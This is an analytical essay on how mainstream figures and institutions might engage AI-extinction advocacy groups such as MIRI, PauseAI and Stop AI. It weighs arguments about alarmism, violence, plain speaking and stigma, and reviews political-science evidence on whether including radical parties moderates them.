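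Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, comes closest to this argument, though he writes mainly about how alarm helped AI companies. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that artificial general intelligence was imminent wanted to slow AI down and ended up promoting it. He says their warnings amounted to free advertising, and were more persuasive because the people giving them were nominally independent of the companies. Calmer predictions and present harms, such as cybercrime and non-consensual deepfake pornography, got less attention.

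Marcus thinks the effect reached the Pentagon. He says the White House came to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to let his company's AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, Pete Hegseth took the work to OpenAI, which signed a weaker contract. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomer community spent years modelling uncontrollable machines but never considered what an impulsive government would do with technology it had heard was "the hinge of history".

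Marcus says only that hype "perhaps in part" explains Hegseth's aggression. The companies' advertising and the popularity of their products could explain much of the rest. His argument also depends on the warnings having been exaggerated. His evidence for this is a list of language models' failures from the summer of 2025, which is old for this field. Mock's claim that the community's forecasts were wrong "nearly without exception" is hard to reconcile with Dylan Matthews's admission that its members were right about how much AI would matter and he was wrong.

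Even if Marcus is right about all of this, it was the companies that received the money and the contracts. He doesn't show that campaigners grew more alarmist because they benefited from alarm, and MIRI, for one, gives other reasons for its turn to public warning. He says he is "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", but wants that preparation to start from a realistic view of present systems. He isn't asking anyone to shun these people.

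Timing and wording can help address the objection that responding to activists rewards blockades. A company can answer activists' letters when they arrive. If it failed to do that, it can meet the letter writers and say publicly that it is responding to their letters. A legislature can go further and act on the underlying problem. If lawmakers require safety reports because Google released a model without one, they are responding to Google's conduct, and they would have the same reason to act if no activist had complained.

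Refusing every approach also teaches people that peaceful requests fail. The Lowy Institute draws an admittedly inexact comparison with the Luddites, the skilled workers who broke machines in nineteenth-century England. They first asked for negotiation and legal protection, and some turned to destruction only after repeated failure. Abrams makes a similar case about the present, citing the 17% of Americans who said in 2025 that they trusted their government to do what is right always or most of the time. She argues that people who see no lawful way to be heard may consider unlawful ones, and hopes that the moratoriums on new data centres under consideration in 14 states would relieve some of the pressure. These arguments rest on history and plausibility, and neither source measures whether concessions reduce violence. Still, they make blanket refusal look at least as risky as a badly timed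 invitation.

### Praise as a tool

Someone who praises MIRI to calm it down probably wouldn't tell MIRI her reason. If she thinks the work is mediocre, she is lying. If she thinks it is good but praises it only in the hope of changing people, her praise is true but a little condescending, because she is treating MIRI's staff as a problem instead of answering their arguments. LessWrong's members value honest argument and are likely to resent this when they notice it. Christopher King's emails to AI ethics researchers ran the same risk.

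Mixed motives are normal and don't make praise dishonest. A teacher who compliments a clear paragraph hopes the pupil will write more like it, and the compliment is sincere as long as the paragraph is clear. Two tests help to separate encouragement from manipulation. The speaker should be willing to say the same thing even if she knew the group would never change, and she should be able to tell the group why she said it. "Your letter was accurate and I'd like to see more work like it" passes both tests. A speaker whose reason is "I hoped a compliment would make you less extreme" fails the second and probably the first.

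Stating the disagreement also helps because it treats a group's members as adults who can take an argument. A critic who thinks PauseAI UK was right about Google and wrong about the need for a pause shows its members more respect by writing both than by leaving out the second for fear of upsetting them.

### From fear of extinction to extreme action

The most serious reason for distance is the claim that belief in near-certain extinction leads to violence. If it does, praise for these groups might help to spread a dangerous idea, and even public condemnation could be justified. Dossier puts the claim in its bluntest form. It asks what moral framework could permit a person who believes that the threat is existential to stop at writing op-eds, and it concludes that the ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". The reasoning has four steps:

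1. AI will almost certainly kill everyone if development continues.
2. Preventing that outcome matters more than almost anything else.
3. The larger the harm, the more extreme the response it justifies.
4. So when petitions and laws fail, violence is justified.

Dossier attributes the third step to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and says that most effective altruists and safety advocates openly embrace this view. But utilitarians judge an act by how much it changes the outcome, not by the size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

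A utilitarian would approve of an attack only if (*p* − *q*) × *V* were greater than *H*, where *p* is the chance of extinction if nobody attacks anyone, *q* is the chance if somebody does, *V* is the loss that extinction would bring and *H* is the harm that the attack itself does. Dossier treats the benefit of an attack as *p* × *V*. But if *p* is 95% and the attack leaves the chance of extinction at 95%, the benefit is zero, however terrible extinction would be. If the attack raises the chance to 96%, perhaps by discrediting the campaign for a treaty, then a huge *V* makes the attack hugely wrong. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a high estimate of risk doesn't by itself justify violence.

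Violence probably wouldn't lower the risk. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and an attack on one executive would leave all of their research intact. MIRI and PauseAI want governments to sign a treaty, which requires public sympathy and officials' cooperation, and an attack would damage both. It would also give companies a reason to be more secretive.

A sincere believer who uses the formula could still misjudge *q* and convince himself that some act of sabotage would buy time. A flat rule against violence is therefore safer than a fresh calculation each time, especially for frightened people. PauseAI has such a rule. Its statement after the April attack called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", with no exception for cases where a calculation might favour it. Many people who fear extinction also reject violence because they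 think it is wrong to hurt people.

A bad argument can still persuade people, and the psychological version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who think the end is close tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She points to the April suspect, who had told podcast reporters that AI would likely end the human race, and to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The Zizians' leader came out of the rationalist community but, as Abrams notes, was unrepresentative of it. Islamic State and white supremacist groups have similarly used visions of collapse to persuade followers that normal rules no longer apply.

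Her main targets are the heads of AI companies, including Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Amodei, rather than the groups outsiders call fringe. She wants companies to describe risks openly and soberly. That advice is hard to follow for someone who finds the sober estimate itself terrifying. Jacob Coxon says many executives already soften their words for the press, and a rule against frightening language could easily encourage more of that.

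A survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues, then at the University of British Columbia, offers some support for Abrams. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains that the team asked 1,409 American adults how near the end of the world is, whether humans will cause it, whether a god will, how much personal control they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as economic, environmental or technological risk, and said how far they would go to address it. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, were more supportive of extreme action, while those who expected a divine cause were less supportive.

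Members of AI-risk communities tend to expect an end that is both near and man-made, so on those two measures the results fit Abrams's worry. But the "extreme actions" in the survey, as Felton (2026) quotes them in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, were spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. None of these is an attack by an individual, and a person could support the spending but abhor an overthrow. Billet's team also found that the people most tolerant of risk were those who saw the end of the world as a good thing, whereas MIRI sees it as a bad one. And because the team only observed what people believed and supported, the survey can't show that one caused the other.

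Belief in the apocalypse is far more common than violence. In the same survey, 28.9% of participants expected the world to end within their lifetime, and almost none of the millions of Americans who share that view attack anybody. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people around the world said the world would end that December. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they never expected to repay, which suggests that most didn't really believe it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because members of Stop AI went to jail for their beliefs and are clearly sincere, although they blocked doors and did not turn to violence.

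People also attack technology without believing it will cause extinction. In the same week as the attack on Altman's home, a man fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". In her June article, Abrams cites the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who traces anger at technology to economic change, shifts in the power of the state and other institutions, and damage to social and personal life. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive may also contribute, by making people desperate. If so, an executive who promises to transform every job may do as much harm as a campaigner who predicts extinction.

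Abrams returned to the subject in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), citing research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear of technology covers much more than fear of extinction, including fear of losing a job, and an association doesn't show which came first. The evidence therefore supports caution about apocalyptic language from anyone with an audience, including chief executives, but it doesn't justify treating everyone who gives a high estimate of extinction risk as a potential attacker.

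Condemnation should have a narrower target, such as a person who threatens or commits violence, or a group that excuses it. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI fits that description as an organisation. Dossier calls their condemnations of the April attack commendable but says they will "ring hollow" until the movement explains what it would do if democracy proved too slow. That is a fair question for campaigners, and the only way to get an answer is to keep talking to them.

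## The case against making moderation the goal

People who favour olive branches and people who oppose them often agree that it would be good if groups such as MIRI and PauseAI became less extreme. Some members of the AI-risk world disagree. They think a researcher who believes AI will probably kill everyone misleads her audience if she says only that it raises some concerns, even if saying so makes her more welcome.

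### Saying what you believe

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that people who believe the danger is extreme should say so loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He was also promoting his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and asked readers to pre-order it.

Soares thinks softened statements misinform people. If a specialist worries about superintelligence but talks to a senator only about terrorists with bioweapons, the senator is misled about what specialists fear. He also thinks such statements are less persuasive, because listeners notice when a remedy doesn't fit the problem. Someone who expects everyone to die but asks only for annual paperwork seems to be hiding something. Listeners also tend to treat a belief as shameful when they see that the speaker is ashamed of it.

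Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, and he says this is compatible with good manners. A speaker can tell senators that they needn't agree, and offer to work with them wherever their interests overlap. Courage doesn't require a high estimate of the risk either. One commenter, who disputed much of the post, strongly agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, and added that the concern could be as modest as "there is a real threat here and society should do more about it".

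Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected to part of this. He wrote that when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners feel they can't comfortably disagree. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty.

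Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. Someone who puts the risk nearer 25% than 90% may think that many ways of stopping AI would make things worse, and so can't honestly just say "this should stop". The commenter compared such a slogan to Iranian leftists' confident calls for an end to the Shah's regime, when the value of ending it turned out to depend heavily on how it ended. A person with these views needs to include the qualifications to speak plainly, because they are part of the belief.

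### Whether plain speaking persuades

Soares's main evidence is the response to his book, which he says is blunt. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. They also did well with eminent people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church.

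Soares is open about much of the selection behind these results. Few of the famous people he emailed cold replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. He tried to keep a table of every approach, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall success rate. People who agree to read a book with that title for a friend of a friend are probably more sympathetic than most. The biggest gap is that nobody sent a gentler version of the book to similar readers for comparison.

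The LessWrong moderator who picked the post for wider circulation found its argument only moderately convincing, for much the same reason. Another commenter replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if MIRI had cherry-picked them, since most authors can't get any like them. That's a fair point, but it is evidence of how receptive some eminent people had become, and they might have been just as receptive to a milder book.

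The political evidence is also hard to interpret. Soares describes SB 1047 as a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to write explicitly about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacked AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and Soares concluded from this that the bill's supporters had instead failed to get their real concern across. He admits that he and his friend each took the same events as confirming what they already thought.

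A critic in the comments asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged he might be remembering his view too favorably. Another reader questioned whether modest demands look suspicious, arguing that few people think climate campaigners are hiding anything when they want to end most carbon emissions but also accept subsidies for solar power.

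ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has spoken bluntly to legislators. Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing British parliamentarians from all parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. The *ControlAI 2025 impact report* gives later figures of more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and over 110 UK lawmakers in a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. These are the organisation's own figures, and there is no milder campaign to compare them with, but they make it hard to believe that politicians refuse to listen to anyone who mentions extinction.

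Opinions at one event in March 2026 are easier to trace. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people at Harvard gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come and was unusually worried to begin with, and there was no comparison group that heard a gentler talk. Given the split between newcomers and experts, the newcomers may also have been responding to the first good case they had heard, and might have moved back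 after hearing more.

Timing may matter as much as wording. One commenter, who had co-written a report mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By 2025, he said, whole government offices took the idea seriously. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) described how people outside the laboratories increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm. Soares's friend similarly cautioned that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

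The softer approach has also had failures. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI had assumed that people who joined over other issues would later come to care about extinction. But when the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, and regards even a protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety pledge as something of a compromise. Outsiders find PauseAI UK's letter about that pledge easiest to praise, so they may be praising work that some campaigners consider a concession.

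None of this would stop Soares from accepting an olive branch. He sought endorsements from the establishment and was delighted to get them. A university that invited him to speak could expect him to come and tell the audience that AI will probably kill them. If the university hoped the invitation would soften his message, it would be disappointed, and he would consider it cowardly to soften it for that reason.

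### What working as a moderate does to judgement

Two months after Soares's post, Shlegeris (2025) made a case for the moderate approach in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He uses "radicals" for people who advocate costly restrictions on AI, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. "Moderates", including him, look for precautions that AI companies could take on a small safety budget, and for ways to make that budget slightly bigger.

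Shlegeris argues that moderates have more reason than radicals to argue carefully because of whom they address. Moderates spend their time trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI, spot weak arguments, and think less of anyone who bluffs. Moderates can add caveats without losing these people's attention, and can see whether they act on suggestions. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and won't listen for long. They can therefore repeat a bad argument for years without anyone correcting it, and they get more attention by using slogans and sounding confident. Shlegeris thinks the effect is large, and says that people who work on radical policy often seem to him sloppy and out of touch.

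He favours a moderate strategy without concluding that radicals are wrong about the danger. He says he is excited about many radical projects, and he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", a view that would alarm most people. He also agrees with the common complaint that moderates become too friendly to AI companies, and he thinks working at one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

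Several readers thought this concession deserved more weight. One argued that the more time you spend with people and the more you like them, the harder it is to see their work as harmful, and suspected that this is the main reason regulators end up siding with the industries they regulate. Another replied that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't doing the harmful work. A third pointed out that company staff test arguments against reality as they see it. They will catch technical mistakes, but a moderate who argues with them every week may also absorb their view of which policies are realistic.

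Yudkowsky replied more harshly, claiming that moderates are selected for believing agreeable things. He cited a forecast from Open Philanthropy whose median date for transformative AI was around 2050. He wrote that people who try to follow reality get called extremists because what is true doesn't depend on what is socially acceptable, though he added that people who love being extremists go wrong too. Others corrected some of his facts, and he accepted the corrections. They also noted that the forecast had very wide error bars and gave about a 25% chance by 2040, while one reader took Yudkowsky's own statements at the time to imply a median of about 2040. The difference between the two medians is real, but it hardly justifies his contempt. And as another commenter told him, mistakes by a few moderates don't refute the claim that moderates' working conditions have some advantages.

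One reader proposed distinguishing moderate strategies, which Shlegeris was defending, from moderate beliefs, which Yudkowsky was attacking. The two are still connected, because a person's strategy determines who their colleagues, friends and funders are. A commenter alleged that Open Philanthropy had once given MIRI a third of what it might have, openly citing signalling as a reason, and had often left applicants guessing what it wanted. He argued that people can start agreeing with funders even if the funders don't punish any particular opinion. Another reader, who remembered effective altruist circles in 2022, doubted that Open Philanthropy had much control over opinion about when advanced AI would arrive.

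Some readers objected to the word "radical". One wrote that few people would call stopping AI radical if everyone agreed it was about to kill them, so the word suggests from the start that radicals have overestimated the danger.

If Shlegeris is right, mainstream researchers can help PauseAI or MIRI more with detailed criticism than with praise. Criticism from people who know how AI companies work would give campaigners the kind of audience he values, and it might make their arguments more careful without changing their demands.

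### The dispute over stigmatising AI developers

In the comments on Soares's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for much more confrontation. He argued that moral judgements are about people, so campaigners who call AI development reckless but won't condemn the people doing it will seem insincere. He wanted society to shame and ostracise AI developers, and later to offer them a way back if they left and blew the whistle on their employers. He said stigma had helped the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons. Without stigma, he thought, laws would be weak, because police and soldiers won't enforce a rule against powerful people unless they believe in it.

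One reader answered that a critic can call a company's goal or a person's work evil without calling the person evil. Someone who hears that her work is wrong can still change it gradually, but calling her evil leaves nothing to discuss. Miller replied that he did want to polarise people. He said that a decade of friendly contact between safety advocates and developers had failed to slow the race, and that it was time to use moral pressure while it could still work.

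The discussion soon turned to comparisons with the Holocaust. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparisons abhorrent. He said the thread didn't make him want to interact with the people who held such positions, and that radicals often hurt their own causes. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic had taken the job believing that it reduced existential risk on balance, and put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%. The researcher thought critics should direct moral blame at clear failures, such as a company breaking its commitments, rather than at a job title.

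Another commenter worried that when a small minority calls a majority evil, onlookers may well decide that the minority is the bad side. He gave militant vegans as an example. Miller cited polls in which most people already worry about AI, and someone else added that the comparison with vegans was weak, since most people eat meat but very few build advanced AI. The first commenter accepted that point. He also observed that earlier campaigns against dangerous technologies had mostly targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, so nobody really knows what happens when campaigners try to shame ordinary researchers.

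Miller's historical examples are all successes, and he chose them himself. A proper test would also count the movements that shamed people and failed. Barak's reaction is one person's, but he is exactly the kind of person Miller hoped to move, and the immediate effect was to make him less willing to talk. (Whether harsh campaigners help or harm their milder allies with the wider public, the radical flank effect, is a separate matter.)

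Miller's position leaves little room for olive branches from AI companies, which he would see as attempts to buy silence. He offers people who resign a way back, which is a conciliatory gesture of a kind, but he demands nearly everything of them first. Soares kept some distance. As the author, he could moderate the thread, and he ruled that asking whether it is cowardly not to name a perceived evil was on topic, but that asking whether AI company staff are evil was sliding towards mere controversy.

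### Judging each piece of work by itself

Someone can reject moderation as a goal without sharing any of these fears. On this view, a reader of a MIRI paper should ask only whether the paper is right, and needn't have an opinion about what MIRI ought to become. This view keeps the argument from accuracy but drops the hope of changing anyone, so it holds even if recognition makes MIRI more confident.

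In the quarrel over the Open Philanthropy forecast, for example, one commenter proposed crediting Yudkowsky with a correct prediction if he had made it publicly in advance, but ignoring his claim that the answer had been obvious. Anyone can say afterwards that something was obvious, so that claim adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky's admirers and critics could both use this rule.

Judging work piece by piece has limits. When readers can't check a claim, it is reasonable for them to consider how often its author has been right. Funders and employers pay for future work, so they have to judge people as well as papers. A sound part of a proposal can also depend on an unsound one. A draft treaty might have an excellent plan for inspecting data centres, but a government that thought extinction very unlikely would have little reason to sign it.

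On the piecemeal view, mainstream researchers should treat fringe groups as fairly as they would treat a colleague, but give the groups' work no special favour. They would therefore offer hardly any olive branches, though a group used to ridicule could still notice the change.

### Changing tactics and changing beliefs

An invitation to a conference is a poor reason to become less worried about extinction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the reason precise:

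new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the belief is true ÷ chance of the observation if it is false)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then sees an experimental result that was three times as likely if AI can be controlled as if it can't. Her odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, and she has become more moderate for a good reason. If a university invites her to dinner instead, her estimate should stay at 90%, because the university would have been about as likely to invite her whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe.

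She might hear a good argument at the dinner, and that could rightly change her mind. Friendly company may also make her willing to examine a belief she had been defending out of habit. In both cases she should change her mind because of the argument, and a sound argument for greater alarm should move her just as readily.

The same reasoning applies to the rewards for being frightened. If a young writer's friends on LessWrong admire bleak forecasts, that is no better a reason for her to raise her estimate than the university's dinner is to lower it. Either kind of adjustment makes estimates less useful to outsiders. A minister who asks ten researchers how dangerous AI is wants each researcher's own judgement, and if half of them have adjusted their answers to please a funder or friends, the minister can't tell which half.

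Tactics are different because people choose them for their effects, including how others will respond. An activist who stops blocking doorways because officials will then talk to her hasn't deceived anyone. Nearly everyone in these arguments wants protest to be nonviolent, and most prefer it to be lawful, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. A speaker can also change her tone without being dishonest, as Soares's polite words to the senator suggest, so long as she still says what she fears.

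A group's demands depend partly on its beliefs about what would reduce the danger and partly on what it thinks it can win. PauseAI can ask Google for a safety report this year and still say openly that it wants a treaty. It would mislead people only if it let them think the report was all it wanted.

An official who dislikes Stop AI's methods could therefore tell its members that she meets only groups that stay within the law, and they could accept that condition without misrepresenting their beliefs. If she also asked them to publish a lower estimate of the risk, anyone who complied would be giving the public a number they thought was false.

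## Does inclusion make radical groups or people more moderate?

An official who meets only law-abiding campaigners hopes that access will change how they behave. Political scientists have studied the same idea on a larger scale, as the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, in countries where mainstream parties let radical ones into normal politics and even into government. The evidence is mixed. Radical parties in office often behave better and sometimes talk more mildly, but Europe's radical right has given up very little of what it wants.

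### Why taking part might moderate a party

Shelef and Shelef (2013), in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel*, describe three ways inclusion could make radical parties more moderate. The simplest is a trade, an idea they take from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, in which a party gives up some of its programme in return for power and resources. Second, people who contest elections and negotiate coalitions may learn that bargaining can win them things they could never get alone, since radical parties rarely win a majority. Third, a party that wants coalition partners, or votes from beyond its core supporters, has to look acceptable to them.

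The party needn't be sincere at the start. It can accept democratic rules as a tactic and, after enough elections, come to value them.

Israel's religious nationalists fit this account well for several decades. Before the state existed, they wanted a theocracy and much more territory, and had doubts about letting non-Jews vote. To join governing coalitions, their party gave up on a theocracy, accepted that non-Jews could vote and reduced its territorial claims. In return it got a say in national decisions, control of a state-funded religious school system and state money for religious services. Its moderates could point to these gains when colleagues demanded ideological purity. In 1957 the party supported Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip.

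Inclusion doesn't always make parties more moderate. Radical religious parties in Greece, Poland and Bosnia took part in elections without moderating much. Jordan and Yemen opened their politics to Islamist parties in similar ways, but only Jordan's became more moderate.

Researchers also use "moderation" to mean several different things, none of which reveals what politicians privately believe. Some read manifestos, which record a party's demands. Others count hostile messages, which is closer to measuring tone, or look at how a party votes and treats its partners, which is closer to measuring tactics.

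### What Europe's radical right gave up

Much of the evidence comes from Western Europe, because mainstream parties there have treated the radical right very differently from country to country. Radical-right parties oppose immigration and claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite. In some countries the mainstream parties refuse to work with them (a policy called a *cordon sanitaire*), and in others they govern with them.

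In an early study of ten anti-immigration parties at several points in time, Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug (2007) concluded that parties shunned by the mainstream stayed extreme while the others became more moderate. They relied mainly on where voters placed each party on a left–right scale. As *Mainstream sellouts* notes, this measures perceived moderation, and voters may see a party as more central simply because respectable politicians have agreed to work with it. When van Spanje and van der Brug used political experts' ratings from 1994 and 1999 instead, they still found a gap of just over one point between the two kinds of party, though from only 15 observations.

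Akkerman and Rooduijn (2015), in *Pariahs or partners*, came to a different conclusion. They looked at the parties' own positions on immigration and integration, the issues that define the radical right. The ostracised parties had not changed much over time. The parties that weren't ostracised hadn't moderated either, and after 2000 they were just as radical as the ostracised ones.

Both studies could be right. The parties that escaped ostracism may have been milder in the 1990s and later become as radical as the ostracised parties. Ratings from 1994 and 1999 would then show a gap that has since closed. The studies also use different measures, and a party can look more moderate overall by moving towards the centre on taxes and pensions while keeping its position on immigration.

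Akkerman and Rooduijn's result is awkward for both sides of the argument about olive branches. They found no evidence that a *cordon sanitaire* freezes a party's positions, an effect that opponents of shunning might expect. But parties outside a *cordon* didn't soften, so the result doesn't support inclusion either.

Governing is a stronger form of inclusion than escaping a boycott, and it had some moderating effect. *Avoiding the mainstream* (Akkerman, de Lange and Rooduijn, 2016) summarises a book of statistical comparisons and country studies. Radical right parties in government hardly compromised on immigration, law and order or European integration, and they kept up their populist rhetoric, but most became reliable coalition partners who followed the rules of parliament. The parties became more radical again when they returned to opposition.

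These parties used ordinary political methods to keep their demands. They traded issues, accepting a partner's economic reforms in return for tougher immigration rules. They also wrote agreements to disagree into coalition deals, which left the Danish People's Party and the Dutch Party for Freedom free to campaign against Islam while supporting a government. The Swiss People's Party used referendums to get around the limits of being in government.

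The Danish People's Party was the most successful. It backed the government's budget every year and seldom opposed its bills, and eventually even the Social Democrats supported the party's former leader as Speaker of Parliament. Over the same period, it reshaped Danish immigration law. Its cooperation therefore doesn't show that inclusion moderated it, since Danish policy had moved towards the party.

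Austria's Freedom Party is the clearest warning that moderation after inclusion may not last. It entered national government in 2000, after dropping some positions on European integration and direct democracy and distancing itself from associations with Nazism. Wolfgang Schüssel, who led its conservative partner, had said he would tame the dragon, and at first he seemed to have succeeded. Then the Freedom Party slumped in the polls, its ordinary members grew unhappy, and in 2005 it split. The faction that stayed in government took a new name, while the Freedom Party went into opposition and fiercely attacked the European Union and immigration. At the next election, the Freedom Party did much better than the faction that had stayed in government.

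Akkerman explains in *Walking Away from the Wild Side* that radical right parties face a trade-off between votes and office. They are niche parties, which compete on a narrow set of issues, and they tend to lose votes when they moderate their policies. But if they want office, a potential coalition partner may demand some moderation in return. The 2016 research suggests that many of them learned to moderate as little as possible.

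The Finns Party was one exception, accepting a bailout for Greece when it entered government in 2015 despite its hostility to the European Union. Akkerman and colleagues also accept earlier research which found that green and religious parties became more mainstream as they prepared to govern. The evidence therefore doesn't show that radical groups in general can't moderate, and a community worried about AI might resemble the greens more than the Freedom Party. But the radical right stayed radical because its supporters wanted it to, and the same pressure could apply to any group that depends on committed people.

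### Ministers moderate more than their colleagues

Party averages can hide differences between members in very different positions. Tzelgov and Wilson (2026), in *Populists in power*, tested whether office changes the individuals who hold it. They expected ministers to moderate more than backbenchers, the coalition's legislators without government posts. Ministers have less time for agitation because they have to keep services running, which political scientists call the pothole theory. Ministers also join an elite whose members must work with civil servants, other parties and foreign institutions, and they usually want to stay in it.

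Tzelgov and Wilson collected about 355,000 tweets by 169 Israeli legislators from 15 parties, from April 2015 to July 2022. Research assistants coded 5,586 tweets by hand, and the researchers used these to train a neural network to classify the rest. A tweet counted as populist if it presented the people as a single virtuous community and attacked an elite or an out-group, such as immigrants or political opponents. About 3% of tweets qualified. The researchers then estimated how a legislator's role affected the odds of posting a populist tweet, controlling for party, age, sex and changes over time.

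| Role, compared with opposition legislators | All parties | Populist radical right parties |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Odds 72% lower | Odds about 47% lower |
| Coalition backbencher | Odds 55% lower | No clear difference |

Tzelgov and Wilson write that radical right ministers were 53% less likely to post populist tweets, but their odds ratio of 0.535 means the odds were about 47% lower, with a margin of error from 17% to 66%. As a hypothetical example, if 4% of an opposition legislator's tweets were populist, the figure for a comparable minister would be about 2.2%. For radical right backbenchers, the odds were an estimated 13% higher than in opposition, but the margin of error easily includes no change.

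So among radical right politicians, only ministers showed moderation, and holding office may not explain all of it. The statistical model controlled for each legislator's party but not for how they had tweeted before promotion. Party leaders may prefer to appoint milder colleagues, in which case some of the gap between ministers and backbenchers existed before the appointments.

The two groups may also have been dividing the work between them. Italy's Northern League became good at having "one foot in, one foot out" of government, with its leaders delivering policies while the party kept picking fights with the establishment. Tzelgov and Wilson doubt that Israel's radical right was organised enough to do this, because its parties kept splitting. A dispute from 2018 looks more like a real quarrel than a performance. Bezalel Smotrich, then a coalition backbencher, accused his own government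 of capitulating to Germany and the European Union when it hesitated to evacuate a Palestinian village.

The longer trend is discouraging. The populist share of Israeli legislators' tweets rose from under 1% in 2015 to between 4% and 5% in 2022, although radical right parties had often been in government. Some former backbenchers and outcasts later became ministers in a government that Tzelgov and Wilson say attacks liberal-democratic norms. They suggest that ministers no longer need to moderate once enough radicals hold office.

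Findings on tone in other countries are just as mixed. Schwörer (2021), in *Less Populist in Power*, studied populist parties' online posts while they were in coalition governments. According to Tzelgov and Wilson, the New Zealand populists in his sample moderated, but the Italian and Austrian ones used more messages hostile to outsiders. Tzelgov and Wilson also describe a study by Breyer (2023), who found less populist rhetoric in Austrian and German parliamentary speeches, and two studies of local government in which parties of both left and right softened their language after taking power, perhaps because local office involves more practical work.

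### What moderation costs the moderates

A party that moderates can lose supporters to both sides. Voters who like the milder message may prefer a bigger mainstream party that already offers it, and voters who dislike it may move to a more hardline rival. Shelef and Shelef call this a squeeze and found one among the same Israeli religious nationalists whose earlier moderation had looked like a success.

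By 1999 the movement had two parties. The National Religious Party, later called the Jewish Home, represented the relative moderates. They saw religious value in the state of Israel as well as the land, and firmly rejected force against the state's institutions. The National Union put the land first and refused to condemn people who used violence to resist the evacuation of settlements. Shelef and Shelef compared votes for the two parties in 1999 and 2009, the only elections that offered such a clear choice between them. They focused on 91 communities where nearly everyone was a religious nationalist, so that changes among other voters couldn't distort the result.

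| Party | Average vote share, 1999 | Average vote share, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| National Religious Party / Jewish Home (relative moderates) | 37.4% | 30.2% |
| National Union (relative radicals) | 26.8% | 31.7% |
| Likud (mainstream, secular right) | 9.2% | 21.5% |

The two religious parties' combined share fell only slightly, from 64.2% to 61.9%, but the balance between them reversed. The radicals' gains were too small to account for all the moderates' losses, and Likud's growth was too large to have come only from other mainstream parties, so Shelef and Shelef conclude that some of the moderates' former supporters switched to Likud. The moderates lost more ground inside Israel than in the West Bank, although Shelef and Shelef had expected the radicals to gain most in the West Bank, where settlers had most to lose from a peace deal.

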